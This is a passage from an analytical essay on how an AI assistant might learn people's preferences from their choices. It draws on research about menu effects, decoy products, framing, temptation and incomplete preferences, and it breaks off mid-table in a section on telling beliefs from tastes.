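Many of the informed buyers still wanted incandescents, and some would pay a good deal extra for them. They are like the diner who likes steak whichever kitchen cooks it. A ban on incandescents, which several countries had adopted, overrides these buyers' choices as well as those of the uninformed. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that a ban would cost the committed buyers more than it would save everyone else, leaving aside any harm to the environment. Their conclusion held under most, but not all, of the alternative assumptions they tried. Without the experiment, a regulator could not have told from sales figures how many buyers were mistaken and how many disliked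 fluorescent light.

The researchers had to assume that the information reached every uninformed buyer, made them attend fully to running costs and had no other effect. Otherwise, they couldn't treat the change in demand as a measure of people's mistakes. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach, and their second experiment, in a home-improvement store, gives some reason to worry about it. Information had no statistically significant effect on what shoppers bought there, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 5 percentage points. Shoppers in the control group may have picked up some of the same information in the store, and everyone had more distractions. An assistant's warnings will usually reach people when they are busy with something else, in conditions more like the store's.

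### Asking for a choice instead of a description

An assistant that is going to interrupt the diner could ask how he feels about steak and about risk and infer his order, or it could tell him about the cook and ask what he wants. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides some evidence for the second approach. In the study, 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and later made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, predicted 74% of the new choices from a person's earlier choices, 71% from their instructions alone, and 65% with no information about the person.

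The difference is small, but two well-selected earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's earlier choices, the match rose to 73%. People also didn't know which method suited them. When they could let the AI use either their choices or their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, a rate Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from guessing.

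What people say they prefer often differs from what they choose. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention that this may be because people don't know what they will choose until they have to. If so, "The steaks are bad tonight. Which would you like?" is a better question than "How much do you care about the quality of the cooking?"

But the experiment doesn't show that an assistant can skip the question and rely on old orders. Ellis and Huang told people the odds of every lottery, so they probably didn't choose based on false beliefs about the chances of winning. The diner's past orders reflect what he believed about each kitchen, and an AI that predicted them perfectly would also reproduce his mistakes. So the most useful choice is one he makes after hearing about the cook.

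### What a message does besides inform

The way an assistant words the news about the cook may affect what the diner orders. On the same evidence, it could say "The waiter says the steaks are overcooked" or "I wouldn't touch the steak". Even if the news is worded neutrally, adding "would you like to change your order?" may suggest to the diner that he should. He could draw a conclusion from being offered a second choice, much as he did from seeing frogs' legs on the menu.

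One way to check for such effects is to look at choices the information shouldn't change. A lesson on compound interest should not change how much someone wants a plain promise of $20 in 36 days, since that involves no interest to calculate. Yet in the 2018 experiment, people who had the lesson valued these plain promises about 8 cents per dollar more than the control group did. The improvement in decisions remained after Ambuehl and colleagues adjusted for this, but even their most successful lesson had influenced people in a way its content didn't justify. The assistant could run an equivalent check by giving its warning to a diner who already knows about the cook. If the warning changes his order too, it is doing more than informing him.

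A true and neutrally worded fact can also make a choice worse. Ambuehl and colleagues mention people who eat too much but overestimate the calories in their food. Accurate labels may lead them to eat more. Similarly, a diner who is told only about the steak may choose salmon that the assistant has reason to suspect has gone off. A neutral adviser should therefore share everything relevant they know about the options, including those the person hasn't chosen.

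False alarms are another drawback. Hiranaka and colleagues built a system that infers from a person's actions what they have misunderstood, and tried it on 20 people playing a cooking game with some of the instructions withheld. It corrected about 90% of the gaps in their knowledge. But players reported an average of 1.64 tips per session that told them things they already knew, compared with 1.90 that helped. They still rated the system 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness, so they seem to have tolerated the useless tips. The researchers also warn that because the system compares people with an expert, it could mistake a valid but unusual strategy for ignorance. In the same way, a system that informs diners could keep warning someone who simply likes overcooked steak.

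### When an assistant cannot stop to ask

If an agent makes 2,000 small choices a day for someone and asks about each one, the person would spend more than eight hours answering, even at 15 seconds per question. The agent therefore has to ask selectively. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes weighing how unclear the person's wishes are and how much harm a wrong action would do against the time and effort of answering.

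In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this comparison. It predicts the answers a user might give, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result beats acting immediately. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specially to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and generally asked less often the more they reasoned. However, the users were language models, so the researchers had to choose the penalty for annoying them.

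Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that asking first often had no advantage when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards. An assistant filling an online shopping basket could therefore put in the salmon, say why, and let the person swap it back before paying. This differs from overriding because the person learns of the change while they can still undo it, which wouldn't be possible once a cook had started on the fish.

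How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else needs their attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one human supervisor, and assign separate penalties to interrupting, answering and delay. They prove that no method that ranks questions by considering each task separately always gives the best order for answering them. An agent with other work may do well to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer elsewhere. In their simulations, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks would delay each other cut the average penalty by 18–31% compared with standard rules. An assistant booking dinner at noon could ask about the steak then and arrange the taxi while it waits.

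If the diner doesn't answer in time, the assistant must either keep his order or override it. With the values used above, overriding does better on average only if there is less than a five-in-eight chance that he simply likes steak. The assistant would have to estimate that chance from his earlier orders, most of which he placed without knowing how good the kitchen was.

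## Whether the inferences people draw from menus are sound

How far an assistant can rely on the diner's past orders depends on how often his inferences from menus are correct. If restaurants that serve frogs' legs usually cook well, an assistant that ignored this clue would order him worse dinners than he orders himself. But if restaurants add frogs' legs to impress customers who can't judge the cooking, an assistant that copied his reasoning would help the restaurants fool him.

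### Why shoppers pick the middle option

People choose a product more often when it is the middle one of three than when it is one of two. For instance, someone torn between a basic camera and a better one may choose the better one after seeing a third that is even better and more expensive. Marketing researchers call this the compromise effect. Like the diner's switch from salmon to steak, it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

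*A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) describes how a fully rational shopper could behave this way. She knows how her tastes compare with other people's, but not which product suits her. Similarly, a man of average build buying a coat abroad may not know the local sizes. If the shop has only sizes 4 and 5, he has to guess. If it also has size 6, he should try the 5, because shops generally stock coats that fit their customers and he is about the middle of them. Size 6 would be much too big for him, but seeing it has taught him something about size 5. Wernerfelt argues that consumers often use rules of this kind. A shopper who considers herself moderately fussy might infer that the middle camera suits people like her.

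The rule works only when the range on display matches the range of customers. In the last week of a sale, the shop may have only large coats left, and the middle one won't fit an average man.

In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (1997), Wernerfelt, Drazen Prelec and Florian Zettelmeyer measured how much of the effect this reasoning explains. Participants chose from different menus, as usual in such experiments, but also indicated where they thought the available products fell on a line from the cheapest and plainest goods to the most expensive and best. If people who see a very expensive camera place the other two nearer the cheap end, someone with middling tastes should choose a more expensive camera than they otherwise would. The researchers used these answers to predict how far choices would shift if inference were the only cause. For the products they tested, the predicted shift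 was two-thirds of the average shift they observed. The predictions also accounted for about half of the variation in the size of the effect across product categories.

Several things could explain the remaining third. People may choose the middle option because it is easy to justify, since it has neither the worst quality nor the highest price. They may also mind an option's drawbacks more than they value its advantages, which would count against both ends of the range. Or a price may seem smaller beside a bigger one. *Comparisons and Choice* (Cunningham, 2011) builds a theory on this last idea, in which people who have seen larger prices care less about a given price difference. Some of the gap may also be error in measuring what people inferred.

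This experiment measured what people infer, but it couldn't show whether the same inference would be right in a shop. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what goes on the menu, so the middle product may have nothing to do with average customers. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) use the psychologist David Funder's distinction between errors, which break a rational rule in the laboratory, and mistakes, which have bad consequences in ordinary life. They compare errors to optical illusions. In a well-known drawing of two tables, one tabletop looks longer than the other although their shapes are identical. People see it that way because they are good at judging depth, and a real table that looked like that would be longer. A man who regained his sight after forty years of blindness doesn't experience the illusion, but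 he has trouble seeing depth. Picking the middle camera in an experiment could likewise be an error that comes from a good habit, if the ranges in real shops are informative.

### What a seller's range can reveal

Emir Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* explains why the inferences people draw from menus might be sound. In his model, some customers know which product suits them, while others know only how their tastes compare with everyone else's. The seller stocks what the informed customers will buy, so an uninformed customer who sees the whole range can work out which product suits her. If some products cost too much to stock, she sees less of the range and must rely more on what she already believed. She may then choose differently from a short menu than from a long one, even though her tastes haven't changed.

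A longer menu can also be less helpful. Suppose that 40% of people like strawberry jam, 20% apricot, 12% fig and 8% quince, and that shops stock the most popular flavours first. A newcomer who has heard of none of these fruits picks a jar at random. She has a 30% chance of liking it in a shop with two flavours and a 20% chance in a shop with all four. If a jar costs $2.50 and is worth $10 to her if she likes it and nothing otherwise, she should buy one in the first shop but not in the second. Overcoming Bias' *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus*, a blog post that quotes Kamenica at length, suggests that such reasoning explains a lot of real shopping. It could explain why Bernheim and Rangel's shopper bought nothing when faced with thirty jams, but only if he didn't already know what he liked.

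Kamenica also shows how a seller can exploit these inferences by adding what he calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality that loses money itself but increases demand for something else in the range. Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg (2016), in *Competition for Context-Sensitive Consumers*, repeat a popular story that the American kitchenware shop Williams-Sonoma had trouble selling a $279 breadmaker until it put a larger one beside it at $429. Their source is a question-and-answer website, so the story may not be true, but it illustrates the method. They add that in Kamenica's model the seller can influence rational buyers this way only if the buyers are unsure what the products cost to make.

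Some invented numbers show how much harm this could do. A woman uses kitchen gadgets about as much as the average customer, but doesn't know for which gadgets an average user needs a good model. The $279 model is worth $320 to her for half of them, but only $200 for the rest, where a basic model would do. The average is $260, which is less than the price, so she won't buy it without more evidence.

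When average users need a good model, keen users need an even better one, so the seller always stocks a luxury version. When average users need only a basic model, hardly anyone wants the luxury version, but a seller who can make it cheaply may stock it anyway as a decoy. A shopper can't see the seller's costs, so she can't tell whether a luxury version is meant for keen users or is a decoy.

| How often sellers add a decoy when a basic model would do | Chance she needs the $279 model, once she sees a luxury version | What it is worth to her on average | Average gain from buying it |
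|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | $320 | $41 |
| A quarter of the time | 80% | $296 | $17 |
| Half of the time | 67% | $280 | $1 |
| Always | 50% | $260 | −$19 |

If sellers add a decoy a quarter of the time, one in five of the luxury versions she sees is a decoy, and whenever she falls for one she pays $79 more than the gadget is worth to her. But she allows for this. When she sees a luxury version, as she does for 62.5% of gadgets, she is 80% confident that she needs the $279 model. When she doesn't see one, she is sure that she doesn't need it. Her confidence therefore averages 50%, which is how often she needs it. Kamenica's buyers are rational in the same way, so a seller can mislead them on some occasions but not on average. If sellers always added a decoy, she would learn nothing from seeing a luxury version and would stop buying. She may still get a poor deal, since a seller with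 no competitors could raise the price to nearly $296 and take most of her gain.

A buyer who takes every luxury version as proof that she needs the $279 model is much easier to exploit. She buys in every row of the table, and in the last row she expects to gain $41 but loses $19 on average.

Suppose an assistant treated the luxury version's influence as a bias and so refused to buy the $279 model. It would harm either woman if sellers added decoys less than about half the time. If sellers added them more often, an assistant that copied the trusting woman's choices would harm her.

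Real shoppers seem to use menus to judge how much quality matters. In *The Discriminating Consumer*, Bertini, Wathieu and Iyengar (2012) report three controlled experiments and one natural experiment in which people would pay more for good products and less for poor ones when there were many alternatives rather than few. They suggest that shoppers take a crowded shelf as a sign that other customers care about small differences. This inference is reasonable if shops stock many versions because customers want them, but a manufacturer may bring out near-identical versions to keep rivals off the shelf.

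### Descriptions that carry information

Most research on whether such inferences are accurate concerns how people describe an option rather than which options are on the menu. Patients think better of a treatment if they hear that 85% of people survive it than if they hear that 15% die. Many psychologists call this irrational because the two descriptions are equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues reply that speakers don't choose between them at random. A doctor is more likely to mention survival when the treatment saves more people than usual, so a patient can learn something from the doctor's choice of words.

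The evidence covers both speakers and listeners. In one study, participants described a research team's record to a manager, and were more likely to describe it by its successes if they had read that the team was strong. In another, each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both were half full. When the experimenter then asked for "a half-empty cup", participants tended to offer the one that had been full.

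Lim Leong, McKenzie and two colleagues tested whether these inferences cause people to judge things differently in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (2017). One group of participants rated a basketball player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots, and valued him more highly if they read "made". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates. The researchers then paired each member of a third group with someone from the second. Members of the third group read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, along with their partner's estimate, which was presented as background information. They valued the player more highly if their partner had read "made". The inference was therefore enough to produce the effect without any difference in wording.

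In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how well a typical player shoots. But the wording of a medical question affected them as much as it affected anyone else. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* similarly suggests that people who put a price on something compare it with comparable goods elsewhere, and so give less attention to the other options on the menu.

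Sher and McKenzie had earlier used the same pairing method with menus. Participants set salaries for job applicants. One applicant had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar programming language, while the other had written 70 but had lower university grades. People who saw both offered more to the one with 70 programs, but among people who saw only one, the applicant with 10 programs received higher offers. People's estimates of how many programs a typical applicant had written also varied greatly with which applicants they saw. When the researchers gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged a single applicant, the reversal appeared again. This is better evidence about the diner than the basketball experiment is, because people were learning from the options they were shown.

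People also tend to defend such responses. McKenzie and colleagues summarise further experiments, not yet published in full at the time. In one, just over half of participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". Reading arguments for or against this made no significant difference. In another, 45% of participants rated the same ground beef differently when the description changed from "85% lean" to "15% fat". All participants then saw the two descriptions side by side, and 15% changed a rating. Only 2% did so after reading arguments on both sides. People who had rated the beef differently put the reasonableness of doing so at 6.4 before the arguments and 6.6 afterwards, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6.

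The third experiment offered a choice between saving 200 of 600 people for certain and a gamble that might save all or none. About a fifth of participants changed their choice when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths, and they too mostly thought this reasonable. But McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that people learn anything from the wording here, and it's hard to see how wording that is the same for both options could favour one. They instead argued to participants that such a problem may have no single right answer.

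These results count against Daniel Kahneman's claim that people who are susceptible to framing wish they weren't. The results are weaker evidence that the responses are sound, since people may defend an answer just because they have given it. Those who had rated the beef the same both times thought rating it differently was unreasonable, at 3.3 on the scale. McKenzie and colleagues note that other researchers using a different method got rather different results.

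A shop also has different motives from a doctor, who usually wants the patient to understand. A butcher may write "85% lean" because it sells more beef. If every butcher does the same, shoppers can't learn from the label how this beef compares with the rest.

### Contexts chosen by a coin

If people respond to a context only because they are learning from it, the effect should disappear when they can see that chance alone decided which context they got. Mazar, Koszegi and Ariely (2013), in *True Context-dependent Preferences?*, tested this with 60 students and a travel mug. Each student named the most they would pay, and a computer drew a price at random. Students whose limit was at least the drawn price bought the mug at that price, so answering honestly was in their interest. The price came from one of two distributions between $1 and $10, one with half of the probability on $1 and the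 other with half on $10. Every student saw both distributions and flipped a coin to decide which would apply.

Two-thirds of the students flipped the coin first and then named a single limit. Their limits averaged $5.08 if they had got the expensive distribution and $2.42 if they had got the cheap one. They all had the same information about the mug, so rational inference cannot explain the difference. The other students named a limit for each distribution before flipping. Their averages were $3.44 and $3.09, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 11 of the 20 gave the same limit for both.

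Mazar and colleagues conclude that the students probably didn't like the mug more when its price was likely to be high, or they would have given different answers when asked about both price distributions. They suspect people were thinking about whether they would get a good deal instead of how much they wanted the mug. In a second experiment, people's offers for a $15 gift certificate averaged $8.48 or $5.24, again depending on the distribution. When the researchers asked another group to consider whether their first figure was too high or too low, the averages were $6.28 and $5.65.

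Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, similarly found that bidders moved towards earlier market prices, even though the experiment was designed so that those prices had no bearing on what the goods were worth to them. Cunningham interprets such results much as McKenzie and colleagues interpret the drawing of the tables. He thinks people may be following a rule that usually works, but they keep following it even when they know the comparison is uninformative. His theory also predicts that inconsistencies will disappear when people make both choices at once, as they largely did with the mug.

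These experiments varied prices rather than the options on offer. A closer test would let the diner flip a coin to decide whether frogs' legs appeared on the menu. If he still switched to steak when they did, he could not be learning about the kitchen. An assistant could more easily ask what he would order from each menu if he knew that a coin flip had decided whether to include the frogs' legs. His answer would help to show whether his usual switch comes from a belief, but Mazar and colleagues warn that their own experiment can't show whether people's joint or separate answers are closer to what they really want.

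### Sellers who profit from the context

In *Competition over Context-Sensitive Consumers*, a later version of Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg (2017), shops profit from buyers who underestimate how much the surroundings in a shop will affect them. At home, buyers compare all the shops' products and choose a shop. They decide what to buy once they are inside. Each shop can offer one product to attract them, another that it hopes to sell, and a decoy.

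Suppose a woman planning to buy wine thinks one bottle is worth $20 to her and another $30. The shop charges $12 for the first and $24 for the second. At home she prefers the cheaper bottle, because it would leave her $8 better off and the other only $6. In the shop, a very grand bottle on the next shelf draws her attention to quality, and she now values everything 30% more highly. The cheaper bottle seems worth $26 and the better one $39, so she expects to gain $14 from the first and $15 from the second. She buys the better bottle and, by the standard she used at home, is $2 worse off than if she had bought the cheaper one.

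Competition doesn't end this. Shops compete by cutting the price of the product that attracts people, until they sell it below cost and make no extra profit overall. Buyers who foresee how they will react can go to a plain discount store instead. Fully rational buyers take the below-cost product, and the shops respond by exploiting the others more. Even someone who only slightly underestimates her own reaction ends up buying something she didn't intend to.

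The woman in the wine shop may have inferred nothing from the grand bottle. Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg think Kamenica's account is important but incomplete, partly because of experiments like the one with the mug. They also don't claim the judgement she made at home was correct. If she appreciates good wine more when surrounded by it, and later enjoys the better bottle, the shop's influence may have left her better off.

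In *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers*, Antler and Spiegler (2024) study buyers who draw inferences from prices rather than menus. The buyers know that a low advertised price tends to come with high hidden charges, but some overlook part of what determines those charges. These buyers' forecasts are right on average, but the buyers still lose money.

To see how, suppose that a bank account is worth $50 before charges, and that the hidden charges are $10 or $30 equally often. Careful buyers can tell which it will be from the advertised price, while careless ones always expect $20. When the charges are $10, careful buyers will pay up to $40 and careless ones only $30, so competition for the account drives the price to $40 and the careful buyers get it. When the charges are $30, careful buyers will pay only $20. The careless ones still offer $30, get the account and lose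 $10. Their forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, but they buy only when they are too low. (In the full model, firms that are better at extracting charges are keener to enter the market, so the charges themselves also respond to the price.)

The same thing could happen with menus wherever buyers compete for the same goods. This would be a particular problem for a value learner that sees only what people bought, because the purchases would overrepresent the times when careless buyers were too optimistic. Evidence that people's inferences are right on average would not show that their purchases were good for them.

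An assistant that serves many customers could get better evidence from returns and sales. If people who bought the $279 breadmaker beside the luxury one return it more often than people who bought it elsewhere, seeing the luxury model probably misled some of them. If almost nobody buys the luxury model, the shop may be keeping it to sell the $279 one, although it might also stock it for a few keen bakers.

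## Menu effects that do not come from beliefs

Some people choose differently from a longer menu even though they have learned nothing from it. Sen describes a party guest who is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He would take an apple if there were two, but he thinks it rude to take the last one, so he takes a pear. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* gives a harsher version, in which the guest can have the last apple or no apple, and may still leave it.

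The guest knows what the apple would taste like, so more facts about it would not change his mind. A value learner that attributed every menu effect to beliefs would have to infer that he thinks an apple tastes worse when it is the only one on offer. It would then correct for a belief he does not hold and give him the apple in front of the other guests.

Luce and Raiffa, who invented the diner, have a similar example about an arbitrator. With invented sums, suppose Ann and Ben must share $100, and either could get all of it. The arbitrator wants each to fall equally far short of the most they could have had, so she gives them $50 each. Then a new rule caps Ann's share at $50. An equal split is still possible, but it would now give Ann her maximum and leave Ben $50 short of his. The arbitrator instead gives Ann $25 and Ben $75, so that each is $25 short. She changed her decision because the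 rule removed options she had already rejected, and she knew all the facts both times.

### Standards that mention the menu

In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but goes home when he also offers her cocaine. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who tell the story with coffee and marijuana, point out that the second offer gives her information about her host. They separate cases like this from the guest's by asking whether someone could state what the person cares about without mentioning the menu. She wants to avoid the company of drug users and the diner wants a well-cooked steak, and both wishes can be stated that way. The guest's concern cannot, because explaining what "the last apple" means requires saying what else is on the tray.

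Full information would remove the menu effect for the woman but not for the guest. If her host was serious about the cocaine, she would have gone home whether or not he mentioned it, had she known all about him. If he was only joking, she left because of a false belief, and correcting it would let her enjoy her tea. A fully informed guest would still take a pear from one tray and an apple from the other.

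That is true of the guest only if he cares about the rule itself. He may instead leave the apple because he thinks somebody else wants it, in which case he might take it if he learned that everyone else dislikes apples. Good manners can depend partly on beliefs, so an assistant would need to know why he is being polite.

Sen's example of fasting shows that a menu can matter even when the person's choice stays the same. Someone who eats nothing when his fridge is full is fasting, but if the fridge is empty he is just going hungry. An observer who recorded only what he ate would conclude that he lost nothing when the food disappeared, but he lost the chance to fast. Sen suggests writing x/S for choosing x from the set S, so that eating nothing with a full fridge and with an empty one count as different outcomes.

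He also imagines a man who reads *The Times* by choice. If the government banned every other newspaper, the man might try to read a banned one or give up newspapers altogether. The ban might change his beliefs by making him suspect that *The Times* had become a mouthpiece. But he might also refuse to read what he is ordered to read, even if he knows it is good.

### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a theory in 2001 in which a menu can make someone worse off by tempting him. In their theory, people have preferences over pairs, each consisting of a menu and the item chosen from it. In its standard form, the value of choosing item *x* from menu *A* is

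u(x) + v(x) − (the largest v of any item in A)

Here *u* is how good the person thinks an item is when he isn't tempted, and *v* is how tempting it is. If he gives in to the most tempting item, the two *v* terms cancel and he gets only its *u*. If he resists, he gets the *u* of the item he chooses minus a term for the effort of self-control.

Suppose fruit has a *u* of 8 and doesn't tempt him at all. Cake has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 2 on an ordinary evening, or 4 when he is hungry.

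| Menu | Ordinary evening | Hungry evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit only | Fruit, worth 8 | Fruit, worth 8 |
| Fruit and cake | Fruit, worth 6 | Cake, worth 5 |
| Cake only | Cake, worth 5 | Cake, worth 5 |

On an ordinary evening he eats fruit whether or not there is cake, but the presence of cake still makes him worse off by 2. He has no false belief about it. A learner could not infer this loss from what he eats alone, but it might infer it from the effort he makes to find restaurants that don't serve cake.

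An unchosen item can also make a meal better. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that Norman may feel guilty about having a sandwich when he could have had salad, and may respect himself more for having salad when he could have had a sandwich. If an assistant removed the sandwich to spare him temptation, he would lose that reason to respect himself.

Bernheim and Taubinsky note that theories of this kind expand what people are assumed to care about until their choices no longer look inconsistent. An analyst can say that Norman cares about both what he orders and when he orders it, and that neither of his two lunch orders was biased, instead of blaming hunger for one of them. His orders fit both explanations, so the analyst would need other evidence to choose between them.

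### Norma and the money

The second account also makes it harder for anyone to choose on Norman's behalf. Bernheim and Taubinsky show why with an example adapted from Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally, because she doesn't want to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and badly wants someone else to make the decision and give her all the money. An assistant that copied her choices would split the money, which isn't what she wants.

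Offering her a different choice doesn't help. Suppose the assistant asks whether she would rather divide the money herself or have a third party award it all to her. Picking the third party would make her responsible for her friend's loss, so she again divides the money equally.

Norma cares about three things together, which Bernheim and Taubinsky write as (x, X, f): the outcome *x*, the set of options *X* she chose it from, and the way *f* she faced the choice. When she picks an equal split, she shows that she likes it at least as much as any other split *that she would have had to choose herself*. Her choice doesn't show how she would feel if she had received the money without choosing. Asking her to compare the two situations only creates a third, in which she is choosing again. This is the non-comparability problem, which arises because the planner's options differ from Norma's even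 when they look the same.

Norma is also a difficult case for the policy of informing people and letting them choose again. She already knows all the facts, and being asked to choose is what she wanted to avoid. She might tell a colleague how much she would like somebody to just give her the money, and the assistant could learn her wish that way. But once she knew that it acted on such remarks, making one would be much like choosing, and she might keep quiet. (Whether the assistant should indulge her at her friend's expense is another question, and the friend would have a view on it.)

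Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, makes the related point that people's preferences can depend on who chooses. The party guest might happily eat the apple if his host put it on his plate. But if his own assistant took it for him, the other guests would probably think that he had taken it. Norma wants somebody else to decide, and she may feel that a choice made by an assistant she set up and could have instructed otherwise is still her own.

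Bernheim recommends assuming that people don't care about the experience of choosing, except when it affects what they pick. He calls this the "least problematic route" to a usable method, since a planner can then do whatever the person would have done. This is mainly an argument from convenience, and the assumption is false for Norma and the fasting man. The assumption seems acceptable for a government setting a tax on millions of shoppers, few of whom will care much about the experience of choosing soap. It is harder to justify for an assistant that serves one person and can find out what she cares about.

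A weaker assumption helps with temptation, namely that the man is tempted only when he is about to eat. He can then choose a restaurant a week ahead without being tempted, and the assistant can use that choice as a guide to where he would like it to book. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that his choices alone can't justify this assumption either. It wouldn't help with Norma, because she would feel just as responsible a week ahead.

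### When no option is best

Norma knows what she wants, even if she can't choose it, but some people have no complete ranking of their options. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks one attribute matters between two and three times as much as another, and has no more exact opinion. Suppose a woman choosing a restaurant feels this way about the cooking and the view. She knows all the scores below, which come from McKenzie and colleagues, though the restaurants' names don't.

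| Restaurant | Cooking | View | Total if cooking counts double | Total if cooking counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Harbour | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| Station | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |

The Market beats the Station at any weight in her range. It beats the Harbour only if cooking counts more than two and a half times as much as the view, and her values don't settle whether cooking counts that much. She isn't indifferent between the Market and the Harbour. If she were, the slightest improvement to the Harbour's view would make it the better choice, but its view score could rise from 7.5 to 7.9 and she would still have no ranking of the two.

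The menu can easily tip such a choice. Adding a fourth restaurant with the Harbour's view but worse food might lead her to choose the Harbour, although she would never choose the fourth restaurant. Marketing researchers have found that decoys like this affect people's choices. Some of the effect may come from inference, but McKenzie and colleagues argue that even where it doesn't, her switch wouldn't show that she had made a mistake. She would have chosen one acceptable restaurant on one occasion and another on the next. Both choices would be informed, because accurate beliefs rule out only the Station.

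She may have no exact weight to find, however long she thinks. McKenzie and colleagues say there is no evidence that people's values are that precise, and no clear reason why they should be. They distinguish her case from one in which a person's values do pick out a best option but the person can't work out which it is. Someone comparing two pensions, for example, may only need help with the arithmetic, and an assistant that did the sums could give them a single answer.

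People can also have values that conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student who must choose between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. Each duty gives him a clear ranking, but he has no principle for deciding between them. He may choose to fight after a conversation about the war, or to stay after reading a letter from his mother. He could be torn even if he knew exactly how both lives would turn out.

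Bernheim goes further, holding that people weigh their reasons only when they have to choose. He describes being troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a professional success and irritated by a mosquito bite, all without any overall sense of how well he is doing. When he has to add these things up, the weight he gives each may depend on what the situation brings to mind. Psychologists call this constructed preference. If preferences are constructed this way, the decoy may affect how much the woman cares about the view while she is choosing, and there is no earlier, truer weight to restore. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather at the time affected decisions with no immediate consequences. They know of no objective grounds for saying that rain biases people and sunshine doesn't, or the reverse.

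The diner values a ruined steak so much less than a decent piece of salmon that no reasonable weighing of his reasons would favour the steak, so choosing it is still not a matter of taste. Incomplete preferences matter mostly when the options are close or very different in kind.

Incomplete preferences can also affect how willing an AI is to let people decide. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices. It can act at once, do nothing or leave the decision to her. They prove that if she is forced to choose between options she can't compare, she will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that thinks she is irrational and is too sure of what she wants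 has less reason to defer to her. The usual method of training language models on human feedback has the same weakness, since it makes people pick the better of two answers even when they can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems must allow for incomplete preferences.

### What a learner should correct and what it should keep

In the formula for the informed choice, the assistant replaced the diner's probabilities with its own, *Q(s)*, and left his tastes alone. To cover the guest and the man who is fasting, it also has to include the menu *A* in what they value:

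Σₛ Q(s) × u(x, s, A)

For the diner and the woman invited to tea, *A* does not affect *u*, so correcting their beliefs is enough. For the others, the assistant should still correct any false beliefs, but it should also treat the menu as part of the outcome. It may then be able to help by changing the menu, for example by bringing the guest a second apple, leaving the food in the fridge for the man who is fasting, or booking the tempted man a table somewhere without cake. A general rule that people are better off with more options, or with fewer, would be wrong for at least one of them.

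The assistant needs a reason to include the menu, since otherwise it could explain away any mistake as an unusual taste. Bernheim thinks the analyst probably has to rely partly on asking people what they care about. He expects this to be less troublesome than asking them how happy they are, because the analyst needs to learn only whether something matters to them, not how much. The guest could presumably say that he doesn't like to take the last one.

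The assistant should accept either the Market or the Harbour for the woman choosing a restaurant, but each evening it has to take its earlier decisions into account. Suppose it has booked her a good table at the Market and moves her to the Harbour, which is no worse by her standards. It then moves her back to the Market, where the only table left has a poorer view, scoring 4.6 instead of 5. This table is also no worse than the Harbour by her standards, since the Market would still score higher if cooking counted triple. But she now has a worse table than the one she started with. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people may protect themselves from such losses by sticking to choices that were arbitrary when they first made them. An assistant could do the same by keeping the first booking unless she asks for a change or a clearly better table becomes available.

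## Whether a learner can tell a belief from a preference

An assistant that corrects false beliefs but keeps tastes that depend on the menu has to tell the two apart, and it may not be able to do so from a person's orders alone. Suppose two men both order steak when frogs' legs are on the menu and salmon when they aren't. Carl, the diner from the earlier example, takes the frogs' legs as a sign of a good kitchen. Hugo doesn't mind how his steak is cooked, but he enjoys it more in a restaurant that serves strange things, so it is worth 8 to him when frogs' legs are on the menu and 2.3 when they aren't. Both men value salmon at 5.

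Whichever menu they see, Carl on average expects exactly as much from a steak as Hugo does. If both choose according to the exponential formula, they are equally likely to order steak from any given menu, so a learner could watch ten thousand of their orders without finding a difference. But when the assistant knows the kitchen is bad and frogs' legs are on the menu, it should bring Carl salmon and Hugo steak.

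The men's orders differ once somebody tells them about the kitchen:

| Menu | What the diner hears | Carl orders | Hugo orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| With frogs' legs | Nothing | Steak | Steak |
| Without | Nothing | Salmon | Salmon |
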